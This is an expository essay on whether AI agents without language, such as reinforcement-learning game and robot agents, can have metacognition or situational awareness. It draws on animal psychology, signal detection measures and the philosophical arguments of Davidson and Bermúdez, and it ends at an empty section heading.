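# Metacognition and Situational Awareness in AI Agents Without Language

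## Agents without language and what is being asked of them

Metacognition is, roughly, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking, as when someone notices that they have forgotten a name and stops guessing. Situational awareness, as AI researchers use the term, means knowing what kind of system one is and what circumstances one is in, and acting on that knowledge. In people, the easiest evidence for either comes from speech, because someone asked how sure they are of an answer will usually say. A language model's answer is weaker evidence, because the model has learned expressions of doubt from human writing and can produce them whether or not anything inside it corresponds to doubt. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) notes that a model may become more reliable in practice by assigning lower confidence to questions that seem difficult, without any knowledge of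 itself.

A program that plays Go, or a robot that returns table tennis shots, produces no reports about itself. Can such an agent model its own knowledge and circumstances, and how could anyone tell?

### Which agents count as nonlinguistic

On a strict definition, a nonlinguistic agent has no text or speech in its inputs, outputs or training data. The training data condition excludes the most systems. Many robots take in camera images and output motor commands, using no language in operation, but have learned partly from text. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) built such an agent for comparison by taking Gemma 3, a model trained on text and images, and training it further to imitate people playing the video game Minecraft with mouse and keyboard. The resulting agent outputs no words, but it fails the definition because what Gemma 3 learned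 from text may affect how it plays.

A vision model trained on captioned photographs is excluded for the same reason, even if it receives no captions after training. If it could distinguish the pictures it classifies reliably from the ones it gets wrong, it might have learned to do so from captions that mentioned blur or poor light.

A strict reading of the rule also excludes a dog that obeys spoken commands, since speech is among its inputs. This exclusion is harder to accept, because to the dog "sit" may be just a noise that predicts a biscuit, and a whistle might work as well. But the strict rule avoids having to decide how much language the dog gets out of the command, and it treats artificial agents the same way. It excludes, for example, an agent described in *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals* (Shanahan, Crosby and colleagues, 2020), which earns reward in a simulated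 playroom by carrying out instructions such as putting a teddy bear on a blue block.

Dreamer 4, the main agent in the work of Hafner and colleagues, only narrowly qualifies as an agent without language. It learns from video and recorded actions, and it receives its task as a code with one slot for each of 20 tasks. Hafner and colleagues note that text embeddings (numerical encodings of written phrases) could easily replace this code, in which case Dreamer 4 would no longer be nonlinguistic. Even with the current code, it can receive written labels as pixels through the game's on-screen crafting menus. Its 2,541 hours of gameplay also come from human contractors, so by imitating them it might pick up the outward signs of their hesitation.

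### Reinforcement learning in one small example

Most agents that meet the strict definition use reinforcement learning (RL), which means they learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Suppose an agent has to sort images of dots into sparse and dense. On each trial it receives an *observation*, here a grid of pixel values, but never the words "sparse" or "dense". It then takes an *action*, pressing the left button for sparse or the right for dense. It gets a *reward* of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

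The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep RL a neural network computes it, and for a given image it might assign a probability of 0.9 to the right button and 0.1 to the left. Training makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected and less likely when it turns out worse. The expectation comes from a *value function*, which estimates the reward the agent will collect from its current situation if it follows its policy. A well-trained agent's value estimate might be 0.99 for an image with three dots, but it would be close to 0.5 for an image at the boundary, where the agent can only guess.

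Even without language, the agent has a number that falls when it is likely to err. One can read that number as a fact about the pictures (those of medium density earn little reward) or as a fact about the agent (it cannot tell which kind those pictures are). Much of the dispute over animal metacognition is about how to distinguish these two readings.

In longer tasks the reward may arrive many actions later, and the value function then estimates a discounted sum:

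V = expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Dreamer 4 uses γ = 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away (50 seconds of Minecraft) counts for about 5% as much as the same reward now.

The dot-sorting agent could also have a third button, which redraws the picture at twice the size. A *model-free* agent would learn how much reward tends to follow pressing that button on similar pictures, and use that to decide whether to press it. A *model-based* agent also has a transition model, which predicts the next situation and reward from the present situation and a possible action. It can work out what the enlarged picture would probably look like and what reward sorting it would bring. Shanahan and colleagues say an agent can use such a model to practise and improve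 its policy, or to plan a course of action before taking it. Dreamer 4 uses its model for practice. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program for Go, chess and shogi, plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead along many lines of play. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL and games, explains how the search and the learning combine. A transition model is primarily a model of the world, but it takes the agent's own actions as input, so it is an obvious place to look for a model of the agent too.

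If the picture vanishes before the buttons light up, a policy that sees only the current observation cannot use the picture to choose a button. A *recurrent* network solves this by keeping an internal state h and updating it at every step from the previous state and the new observation, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ). Training determines what the state retains. Other designs keep a fixed stretch of the past instead; Dreamer 4 has access to the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds. In either design, whatever the agent retains of the picture after it vanishes is information that an onlooker cannot get from the screen. The better animal experiments depend on private information of this kind.

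### Agents of 2025 and 2026 that learn without text

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a clear recent example of an agent without language. Generals.io is a strategy game on a grid in which each player sees only their own cells and the ones next to them. The agent's input is 38 layers of information about the grid, including the location of the enemy base once the agent has spotted it, plus a 512-step history of the opponent's total army and land. Its output is a move. It receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no other reward. The network starts from random settings and learns by self-play, playing both sides, without data from human games. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The network is a transformer, the architecture that language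 models use, so an agent's architecture doesn't show whether it uses language.

World-model agents, a second family, learn to predict the results of their actions and then train on those predictions. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded play, though it did so in only 0.7% of hour-long episodes. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier milestone, in 29% of them, compared with 11% for the player built on Gemma 3. Its predecessor in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) is a purer case for this report because it found diamonds from scratch, with no human players to imitate. In robotics, *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026) describes Ace, a Sony AI system whose control relies on model-free RL. TechRadar reported that Ace won three of its five matches against elite players.

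Some investors now back learning from experience as a route to much more general systems. Ineffable Intelligence, former DeepMind researcher David Silver's London company, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 to pursue superintelligence through RL (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Richard Sutton, a founder of RL, has left Keen to start a lab that aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). It is doubtful that the systems these labs build will remain nonlinguistic. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, who are investors in the company, promise a learner with no pre-training and no imitation, but they hope it will rediscover language.

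### Having a capacity and detecting it

Whether a nonlinguistic agent can have metacognition or situational awareness is a separate question from whether an observer could detect them in an agent that cannot report, though the two are easily confused. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review centred on language models, notes that some scholars think genuine metacognition depends on linguistic structures, which let a creature attribute mental states to itself. If they are right, no nonlinguistic agent has metacognition, and there is none to detect. The review also notes that, without self-report, the evidence for animal metacognition depends on how one interprets behaviour. This makes metacognition harder to detect in animals but does not settle whether they have it.

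The lack of words makes detection harder, though perhaps by less than one would think, because what people say about their own uncertainty is also behaviour that needs interpreting. Psychologists commonly measure metacognition in people by how well their reported confidence matches their actual performance, but *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* points out that rules of thumb can produce a good match without any awareness of internal states.

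Researchers can also look for evidence of metacognition in an artificial agent's internal activity, as well as in its behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) distinguishes work on the confidence that language models express from work that extracts representations of confidence from their hidden states. The second approach does not require language, so it carries over directly to RL agents. A researcher could train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a quantity out of a network's internal activity, to predict the dot-sorting agent's errors before it presses a button. Success would show that the network contains information about its likely errors, but not whether the agent uses that information.

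### Animals as the comparison, and its limits

Animals are the natural comparison because they cannot answer questions either, and psychologists have long studied their minds by training them with rewards. Shanahan and colleagues see an RL agent's situation in a simulated three-dimensional world as fundamentally analogous to an animal's. In their view, a researcher can present any cognitive challenge to the agent as a task of obtaining one kind of reward.

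Animal research is useful here mainly for its experimental controls. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes a good experiment as one whose task requires only the capacity under study and basic functions the animal already has, such as moving about and wanting food. The experimenter must also remove every other route to success, such as smells that would let a rat find food in a maze without remembering where it had been. Another control is to change the task. Shanahan and colleagues cite an experiment in which rooks had to get food out of a transparent tube by moving a stick in the right direction; moving it the wrong way dropped the food into a trap. A bird could learn this by association alone, so the experimenters rearranged the working parts. Some of the birds still succeeded within a few trials, which counted as evidence that they had understood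 how the tube worked.

RL researchers have often tested their agents more leniently than comparative psychologists test animals. Beyret and colleagues note that RL researchers usually train an agent on many mazes and test it on new ones drawn from the same distribution, whereas a comparative psychologist cares about the first encounter with a type of maze and would consider practice on similar ones a flaw in the experiment. The difference between these standards matters more as agents get more practice. Straka and colleagues' simulator runs at more than 40 million frames per second on one processor. An agent with that much experience may have already seen something similar to any stimulus a tester could devise, so a correct response is little evidence of how the agent produced it.

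The comparison between animals and RL agents has other weaknesses. An experimenter can assume that a monkey sees objects, but an RL agent may be exploiting correlations among pixels, as Shanahan and colleagues warn, so it can fail a test of memory or self-knowledge for reasons unrelated to either. Animals also have bodies with several competing needs and live continuous lives, whereas an agent typically has one reward signal and runs in separate episodes.

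Ancestry matters most for this question. When a monkey and a person behave alike on a test, their common descent is some reason to think that similar processes produce the behaviour. A neural network shares no ancestor with either, so the same behaviour from a network is weaker evidence of similar processes. However, a network trained from random settings has no evolutionary past to reconstruct. All its abilities came from its design and training, and researchers can keep a complete record of both.

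The Animal-AI Environment, an attempt to put the comparison into practice, is a simulated arena with walls, ramps, tunnels and movable boxes, in which green spheres stand in for food. In the version that Beyret and colleagues released, the agent is itself a sphere, with a single camera and nine actions (forward, backward or neither, combined with a left turn, a right turn or neither). Its only direct information about itself is its speed, a rough substitute for an animal's sense of its body. The agent receives a reward for touching food, a punishment for touching certain zones on the floor, and a small penalty for each moment that passes. One test of object permanence, the understanding that hidden things continue to exist, holds the agent still while a green sphere drops behind a wall, then lets it search.

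In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025) present a later version of the environment with a testbed of 900 tasks. People can also play these tasks, so humans and RL agents can face the same problems. The tasks cover spatial reasoning, working memory, number and tool use, but not metacognition. However, the newer version includes buttons and reward dispensers, which an experimenter could use to build a trial that the agent may decline in exchange for a small, certain reward.

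## What counts as metacognition

Suppose an agent in such a trial took the small, certain reward exactly when it would otherwise have failed. Whether this showed metacognition would depend on the definition, which researchers disagree about. The strictest definitions require an agent to judge that it does not know something, while the loosest might include almost any system that regulates itself.

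### The picture from human psychology

In 1965 the psychologist Joseph Hart showed that when people cannot recall something, their feeling of knowing it is a fairly reliable guide to whether they will remember it. John Flavell, who studied children's thinking, coined the words "metamemory" and "metacognition" in the 1970s. In *Metacognition* (2025), the philosopher Joëlle Proust explains that Flavell considered metacognition a form of social cognition. On that view, people understand their own minds with the same concepts they apply to other people's, so children have no metacognition until they can attribute mental states, at about age five.

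Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, gave a more mechanical account, which became the standard one. They divide cognitive processes into an object level, which learns and remembers, and a meta level, which contains a model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information up from the object level, which updates the model, and control is the flow of information down, which can start, continue or stop a process at the object level. For example, a student learning vocabulary estimates how well she knows a word, compares the estimate with the standard she thinks the exam requires, and moves on when she has reached it.

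Nelson and Narens's definition of metacognition excludes a system that issues commands without feedback and a spy who has information about a system but cannot affect it. It also excludes two department chairmen discussing their departments, because neither is "meta" to the other. The definition does not require monitoring to be accurate. In an earlier experiment, Nelson and a colleague told college students to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, and the students later recalled only 49% of the items. Their monitoring was poor, but it still determined when they stopped studying.

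### From hard pictures to "I do not know"

Nelson and Narens mainly studied monitoring through people's reports about themselves. For an agent that makes no such reports, it helps to start with something that is clearly not metacognition and add one feature at a time, using the dot-sorting agent as the example.

The minimum condition is that the agent's behaviour varies with difficulty, as when it makes more mistakes on pictures near the boundary. This condition is very weak, because even a pair of scales, which nobody thinks can be in doubt, meets it by taking longer to settle when the two weights are nearly equal.

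A trained agent also contains a quantity that tracks its chance of being right, such as the higher of the two probabilities its policy assigns to the buttons. The agent might use this number only to choose which button to press.

The next ingredient is a process that uses the quantity to control the agent's own processing. Suppose a component checks the two probabilities and, if neither exceeds 0.7, runs the picture through the network again at a higher resolution before the agent responds. The agent then puts more effort into pictures it is likely to get wrong. *Trading mental effort for confidence in the metacognitive control of value-based decision-making* presents a similar model of human choice. Fast, automatic processes supply rough values for the options and a first estimate of how hard the decision is. The person then uses attention and memory to refine the values, weighing the effort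 against the confidence it brings.

None of this requires the agent to represent the uncertainty as its own. The psychologist Josef Perner has argued that an animal that declines hard trials may only be judging that those trials are difficult. Langland-Hassan's *Unwitting Self-Awareness?* calls this "Perner's Challenge" and repeats his comparison with saying that a room is hot, which depends on the speaker's state but is about the room. To represent uncertainty as its own, the dot-sorting agent would have to separate facts about the picture from facts about itself. For example, it might expect the same picture to become easy after more practice, or to be easy already for an agent with a better camera. O'Neill (2025) describes an emerging view that human metacognition includes representing uncertainty as one's own. On this view, people work out how probable a proposition is from a self-centred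 frame of reference.

Finally, the judgement "I do not know" also requires a concept of knowledge that applies to other people as well as to oneself. Langland-Hassan proposes that a sense of difficulty could lead to this judgement if a person learned a rule to believe that she does not know the answer whenever a question is very difficult. The rule would fill a gap in the view of some philosophers who, following Gareth Evans, hold that a person finds out whether she believes it is raining by considering the weather, without looking inward. No fact about the weather can tell her that she has no opinion on the matter. If people do follow such a rule, then the sensitivity to difficulty found in monkeys is one component of human self-knowledge, even if monkeys have no self-knowledge.

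### Procedural metacognition and the two systems

Researchers who credit animals with metacognition usually require a process that monitors and controls cognition, but don't require the animal to have concepts of mental states. *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (Proust, 2019) defines metacognition as the abilities by which an individual monitors and controls its own cognitive activity, which is activity aimed at getting information, such as recalling a name or telling two shapes apart. Proust separates procedural metacognition, which works through feelings such as uncertainty, from declarative metacognition (she calls it conceptual or analytic), which works through beliefs about oneself and the task.

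Having a name on the tip of the tongue illustrates how procedural metacognition is supposed to work. Searching for the name produces cues, such as how quickly fragments come to mind and how many candidates compete. The person is unaware of these cues, but her brain has learned from past searches which ones accompany success. Together they produce a feeling of knowing, which keeps her searching. Proust, in *How does metacognition work?*, stresses that this feeling depends on how the search is running and not on what it has found, so wrong fragments can produce as strong a feeling as right ones. The brain learns by comparing its present confidence with a running average of how earlier confidence turned out. It uses the difference as an error signal, much as an RL agent uses the difference between actual and expected reward.

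Young children provide some evidence that the two kinds are separate, because they can track their own accuracy before they can judge it. Proust describes an experiment in which three-and-a-half-year-olds learned pairs of animals and objects, took a memory test, and then rated their confidence on a row of five smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they had forgotten, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they had answered correctly.

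Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, draw a different conclusion from a similar separation in adults. In an experiment they both worked on, autistic and non-autistic adults rated their confidence explicitly and also did a task modelled on the animal ones, in which they could decline hard trials. The two measures were almost uncorrelated in both groups. The autistic adults declined trials as well as the others did but were worse at rating their confidence. Proust takes this kind of separation to indicate two forms of metacognition. Carruthers and Williams infer that the animal task does not measure metacognition at all, because it seems to share nothing with the judgements the term was coined to describe. Unreliable measures can also produce a correlation near zero, but they would not easily explain why autism affected only one of the tasks. The data support a separation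 but do not settle whether the ability to decline trials counts as metacognition.

Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, offer a definition that is easier to apply to a machine. They count a control process as metacognitive if it uses a representation of some property of a cognitive process. Suppose a population of neurons represents the length of a line by its average firing rate. The spread of firing rates across the population shows how closely the neurons agree, and so how reliable the estimate is. On their proposal, the spread becomes a metacognitive representation only when the brain uses it to decide how much influence the estimate should have. Control that uses only values or goals, such as turning towards the more rewarding of two objects, is not metacognitive.

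Shea and colleagues distinguish two systems of metacognition. System 1 metacognition is fast and automatic, works inside one individual, and exists in many animals. They think simple reinforcement learning could produce it. System 2 metacognition is slow, relies on working memory, and makes its contents available for report. They propose that it exists so that people can coordinate. For example, two people hunting a rabbit can tell each other how well they see it, then give more weight to whoever has the better view.

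The proposal includes a test for animals. An experimenter trains an animal to seek its reward after decisions that are probably right, then reverses the rule so that seeking the reward succeeds only after decisions that are probably wrong. An automatic link between a confidence signal and reward-seeking would not prepare the animal for the reversal. Shea and colleagues expect system 2 metacognition to be unique to humans, so they predict that nonhuman animals will fail. An experimenter could give an RL agent the same test, but relearning the task over thousands of trials would not count as passing.

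### Above another process, or about it

In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers criticizes researchers for using "metacognition" to mean both executive processes, which monitor and control other processes, and metarepresentational processes, which represent the individual's own mental states. He points out that a process can be executive without being metarepresentational. For example, in one memory test, a monkey sees a picture, waits, and then either takes the test or declines it. It could follow the rule "take the test only if X was on the screen", where a memory image supplies the X. The monkey needs a memory to follow this rule, but the rule doesn't mention remembering.

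Carruthers and Williams require a metacognitive process to be about another process as well as above it. This does not require concepts. Someone who sees a bear as a shadowy shape in a forest can think "that might be dangerous" without recognising it as a bear. Similarly, an animal could in principle represent its own uncertainty without classifying it as uncertainty. But Carruthers and Williams think the experiments so far give no reason to believe that animals do this, because sensitivity to the risk of losing a reward could explain why animals decline hard trials.

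Shea and colleagues nominally meet this requirement, since they too ask for a representation of a cognitive process. The disagreement is over what makes a signal represent a process instead of the world. For Shea and colleagues, that depends on how the system uses the signal. Langland-Hassan warns that if controlling or calibrating another process is enough, then swatting a fly involves metacognition, because the brain's movement system constantly predicts and corrects its own output. Other critics have made the same objection about keeping one's balance. Proust replies that metacognition serves informational goals and works through conscious feelings. Squinting qualifies because the person is trying to see better, but the pupil narrowing in bright light does not, because its function is to protect the eye. The appeal to goals seems workable for artificial agents, but the appeal to conscious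 feelings is not, because nobody knows how to check for them in a neural network.

A further distinction, between model-based and model-free metacognition, allows a middle position. Model-based metacognition uses at least a simplified model of the thinker's own mind, while model-free metacognition represents one of the thinker's mental states or processes without one. The terms usually mean something else in RL, where AlphaZero counts as model-based because it has a model of Go, even though that is not a model of a mind.

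The evidence that confidence judgements and declining share no resources counts against model-based metacognition in animals. There is a better case for model-free metacognition in two areas. The first is curiosity, interest and failed memory search. When a bird searches its memory for a food store and finds nothing, the resulting signal may have the content *unknown*, which is about the bird's information rather than the food. Carruthers and Williams (2019) had given such states purely first-order content, as a question such as "where the food is". The second area is mental effort. Many animals can decide whether a task is worth concentrating on, and the decision seems to depend on a signal that grows with the attention and working memory in use, as loudness grows with the strength of a sound. A program that monitored how much of its search budget it was using, and stopped when further search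 was no longer worthwhile, would have something similar.

### Four hard cases

A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a target and runs the heating until the two match. It has feedback and control, but it monitors a room, so it isn't metacognitive under any of these definitions. A thermostat with three thermometers could ignore any reading far from the other two, and would then be weighting its sources of information by their reliability. Shea and colleagues count the spread of firing rates as metacognitive because it is used for this kind of weighting. Whether this thermostat meets their definition depends on whether taking a temperature is a cognitive process, which can't be determined from the definition. Carruthers would exclude the thermostat because it only compares temperatures with one another.

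Attention controls what an animal perceives in detail, but Carruthers and Williams treat it as a clear case of something that is not metacognitive. The brain monitors unattended sights and sounds for anything relevant, but it assesses whether the things themselves matter, not the states that represent them. Shea and colleagues could agree about attention that follows a loud noise or a valuable object. But if an animal looked again because an internal measure of reliability was low for its first impression, their definition would count that as metacognition.

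An image classifier might give a picture a 0.6 probability of showing a cat. That number tracks the classifier's chance of being right, and it is naturally read as being about the animal in the picture. If the program only prints the most likely label, the number controls no further processing and the classifier fails every test. If a second component sends every picture that scores below 0.7 to a slower, better network, the program plausibly has the kind of metacognition that Shea and colleagues describe. Carruthers could still say that the component responds to unclear pictures rather than to the classifier's uncertainty.

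That reply is harder to defend for an ensemble, a set of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. Suppose five networks each give a picture a probability of 0.5 of being dense. All five place it on the boundary. For another picture they give 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is again 0.5, but the networks disagree, which usually means that their training did not determine how to classify pictures of this kind. More training could remove the disagreement without any change to the picture, so disagreement is a better candidate than output probability for a signal about the agent's own knowledge. It closely resembles the spread of firing rates across a population of neurons and, like that spread, counts as metacognition only if the agent uses it. A sceptic could still interpret it as a signal that the picture is unfamiliar. To rule that out, a researcher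 would need evidence that the agent treats unfamiliarity as a fact about itself.

### Measuring how well confidence tracks accuracy

Whatever confidence represents, researchers can measure how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. They have to distinguish this from skill at the task. *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious* (Comstock, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of Sherry and Shirley. Sherry gets more answers right, but Shirley is the better metacognizer because she is better at judging which of her answers are right. Researchers also have to account for bias, since some people are confident about everything.

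Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under noise, separates the three. For the dot-sorting task, let H be the proportion of dense pictures the agent calls dense, and F the proportion of sparse pictures it calls dense. Its skill at the task is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. An agent with H = 0.84 and F = 0.16 has d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2. Pure guessing gives 0.

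Now suppose the agent also marks each answer as high or low confidence. An ideal agent would base its confidence on the same evidence as its answer, and be more confident the further the evidence lay from the boundary. Meta-d′, a measure introduced by the psychologists Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau, is the d′ an ideal agent would need for its confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the actual agent's does. The ratio meta-d′/d′ compares the quality of the confidence with the quality of the answers. The following three invented agents each sort 1,000 pictures, half of them dense.

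| Agent | Right answers | High confidence when right | High confidence when wrong | d′ | meta-d′ | meta-d′/d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 841 | 500 (59%) | 23 of 159 (14%) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 841 | 500 (59%) | 57 of 159 (36%) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 691 | 411 (59%) | 110 of 309 (36%) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agents A and B sort equally well, but B is more often confident when it is wrong. B's confidence is only as informative as that of C, a much weaker sorter, so it doesn't reflect some of the evidence behind B's answers. Agent C makes many mistakes, but its confidence is as informative as its evidence allows. If A reported high confidence more often, for 82% of its right answers and 42% of its wrong ones, its meta-d′ would still be 2, because only its bias would have changed.

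A high ratio of meta-d′ to d′ does not show that an agent has a model of itself. An ordinary classifier might have a ratio close to 1 when meta-d′ is calculated from its output probabilities, even though it does not use those probabilities to control further processing. When confidence is measured from the agent's behaviour, such as a bet, a high ratio also shows that information about accuracy affects the agent's decisions.

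### Metacognition and consciousness

An agent could make very accurate confidence judgments without feeling anything, unless metacognition requires consciousness. Comstock thinks metacognition requires consciousness by definition. He asks how he could think about his own thinking without being conscious of who is doing the thinking, and he notes that people do not metacognize under general anaesthesia. He does not think consciousness requires metacognition, because people are usually conscious without reflecting on their thoughts. Some theories of consciousness disagree, and hold that a conscious representation always has a metacognitive component, such as a degree of confidence.

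Shea and colleagues think metacognition can occur without awareness. They cite skilled typists who slow down after errors they do not know they have made, and people who suppress responses to images that flash by too quickly for them to see. The second example is weak evidence because suppressing a response may not require representing one's own processing. Their most telling case is a patient who had no conscious experience of mental effort but still adapted her behaviour to the difficulty of a task. Some signal of difficulty seems to have guided her without any feeling of effort, though she is a single case. Comstock would prefer to call such unconscious processes cognition rather than metacognition, but under either label the patient's ability to adjust would not depend on feeling effort.

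Proust takes a position between these two. The cues behind a feeling of knowing are unconscious, but she argues that the feeling itself has to be conscious. In her view, an animal must weigh its chance of success against rewards, risks and effort, and feelings let it compare them all on a single scale. RL agents give us a reason to doubt this argument, since their value functions already express all of these as expected reward. Proust also reports that the neuroscientist Chris Frith, one of Shea's co-authors, suggested that monitoring produces conscious feelings only when they help people communicate, for instance by telling others how sure they are. If Frith is right, an agent that never communicates could monitor itself well without needing the feelings.

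## Whether thinking about one's own thoughts requires language

An agent could monitor itself well and still be unable to judge that it knows or doubts something. Some philosophers think such judgements require language. Donald Davidson held that a creature without language has no beliefs at all, so it has none to reflect on. José Luis Bermúdez allows that creatures without language can think, but argues that they cannot think about their thoughts. Neither argument rules out procedural metacognition, because it needs no concepts of mental states. But if either argument is right, no amount of training could give a nonlinguistic agent declarative metacognition.

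### Davidson on belief and the concept of belief

A dog chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple, but the dog misses the turn and barks up the oak. In *Rational animals* (1982), Davidson doubts that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, though most people would say it does. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, but it makes little sense to ask whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree. It is also unclear how the dog could think of the oak as a tree without many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water.

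Davidson admits that these doubts suggest only that there can't be much thought without language. His main argument goes further. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), reconstructs it roughly as follows, using "propositional attitudes" for states such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is so:

1. A creature with any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
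3. A creature with the concept of belief has language.
4. So a creature with propositional attitudes has language.

Davidson's reason for the second premise is that a believer must understand that beliefs can be mistaken. He treats surprise as the sign of this understanding, because a surprised person has noticed that the world is not as she believed. He does not claim that thinking is silent speech, or that each thought needs its own sentence.

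Davidson supports the third premise with what he calls triangulation. Murphy's lecture notes, *Donald Davidson*, explain it with an invented example. Two monkeys each learn how the other reacts to lions. In poor light, one reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other sees both the lion and the wrong reaction, so it has an example of a mistake. A monkey living alone could make the same error and suffer for it, but in Davidson's view it would never get the idea that it had been wrong.

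Few people dispute the first premise. Roskies bases her objection to the second on evidence from young children. Two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and nobody doubts that they have beliefs. Yet most developmental psychologists hold that children cannot pass a false-belief test until they are about four. The test requires predicting what someone with a mistaken belief will do. If the concept of belief is whatever that test measures, these younger children have beliefs without having the concept.

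A defender of Davidson could require less, perhaps only a grasp that the world may differ from how one takes it to be. But then the third premise becomes doubtful, because infants seem to have that much before they can speak. In an experiment by Karen Wynn, five-month-olds watched one toy and then another go behind a screen. When the screen dropped, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer at outcomes that violate their expectations. If looking longer is a sign of surprise, and surprise shows that a creature has the concept of belief, then having the concept does not require language.

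The looking experiments are weaker evidence than Roskies needs. They show that a mismatch between expectation and observation affects attention. The dot-sorting agent also registers a mismatch when it expects a reward of 0.9 and gets nothing, and hardly anyone would credit it with a concept of belief on that basis. Davidson could insist that real surprise includes recognising that one's earlier belief was false. He would then have to show that this recognition depends on speech. Triangulation doesn't show this because, as Roskies points out, two creatures could compare their reactions to an object without exchanging sentences.

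On an intermediate reading, having the concept of belief means being able to attribute mental states to others. Roskies cites evidence that low-ranking primates approach food near a dominant male only when he cannot see it. She concedes that no compelling evidence shows nonhuman animals attributing beliefs as such, so the third premise might be true on this reading. But Davidson gives no argument that a believer must be able to do this. She thinks his case seems convincing because readers take "concept of belief" in a weak sense in the second premise and a demanding sense in the third. That seems right, and it means the argument does not work against animals or machines until someone supplies a single sense that makes both premises true.

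### Bermúdez on holding a thought in mind

Bermúdez's argument is narrower and harder to dismiss. It concerns the *vehicles* of thought, meaning whatever carries a thought, as printed words carry a story. He presented it in his book *Thinking without Words* (2003) and gave a more detailed version in 2018, which Bernués and Jorba (2025), in *Bermúdez's view on inner speech*, set out in nine steps. In shortened form:

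1. To think consciously about a thought, one must hold that thought in mind.
2. This requires a vehicle that is accessible to consciousness.
3. The vehicle must also reveal how the thought is put together from its parts.
4. Images are accessible to consciousness but do not reveal this structure.
5. Sentences in a "language of thought", an inner code in which some philosophers believe the brain works, have the structure but are not accessible to consciousness.
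6. Only sentences of a public language are left, so only creatures with such a language can think about their thoughts.

The third step matters because Bermúdez is interested in reflection, such as asking whether one belief supports another. Someone may wonder whether she is right to believe that every train is late. A mental picture of a late train will not help her because, unlike a sentence, it does not distinguish "every train is late" from "this train is late". Bermúdez thinks the sentence usually occurs in inner speech, though he accepts that a person could say it aloud or write it down.

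Butterfill (2004), in *Review of Thinking without Words by Jose Luis Bermudez*, objects to Bermúdez's argument by elimination. Bermúdez concedes in the book that we have little idea what the vehicles of nonlinguistic thought might be. If so, he cannot have ruled them out. Butterfill adds that even a successful elimination would not explain why sentences used for communication should be the only vehicles of thought that a thinker can reflect on.

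Bermúdez's argument by elimination seems to overlook maps. Like a sentence, a map has parts that can be rearranged to represent something different. A traveller with two maps of a valley can see that only one shows a bridge, and doubt the older map. It is harder to see how a map could express a conditional such as "if the bridge is down, the shop is shut", so maps would support only some reflection. But even limited reflection would be enough to refute his claim that reflection without public language is impossible in principle.

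A different reply is that a thinker may not need the vehicle at all. Lurz (2007) argues in *In defense of wordless thoughts about thoughts* that Bermúdez seems to confuse vehicles either with thoughts themselves or with the representations people use to hold thoughts in mind. The second distinction applies when a student wonders whether "the thing we proved on Tuesday" is true. Her phrase picks out the theorem without revealing its structure. If a label can pick out a thought this way, it need not be a sentence, and perhaps not even a word.

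Bernués and Jorba argue that inner speech poses a dilemma for Bermúdez because it is often very condensed. A person may think only "supermarket!" to mean that she must get to the supermarket before it closes. Bermúdez accepts that sentences are often ambiguous and says that unconscious processes settle what they mean. If those processes can supply what is missing, the single word should work as well as the full sentence. If the words themselves have to display the thought's structure, ordinary sentences are often inadequate too, because their grammar can disguise their logic. People would have to reflect in something like logical formulas, which hardly anyone does. Bermúdez could answer that fixing a thought's content is different from displaying its structure, but he would then have to say how much of the structure the words must display.

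The same critics cite experiments that occupy people's inner speech during a task. In 1981 Evans and Brooks asked people to judge whether conclusions followed from premises while repeating a counting sequence aloud. They did no worse than a control group, and answered faster. In a later study, adults repeated speech from headphones while watching silent cartoons and choosing the likeliest ending. Repeating the speech lowered their scores generally, but did not specifically impair their ability to take account of what a character believed.

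These results are suggestive, but participants may have kept more language available than the experimenters intended. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, warn that many tasks meant to block language occupy the brain areas for hearing and articulating speech rather than those that handle words and grammar. Counting aloud probably leaves much of the word and grammar system free, so repeating connected speech is a better test.

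### What Bermúdez leaves open to creatures without words

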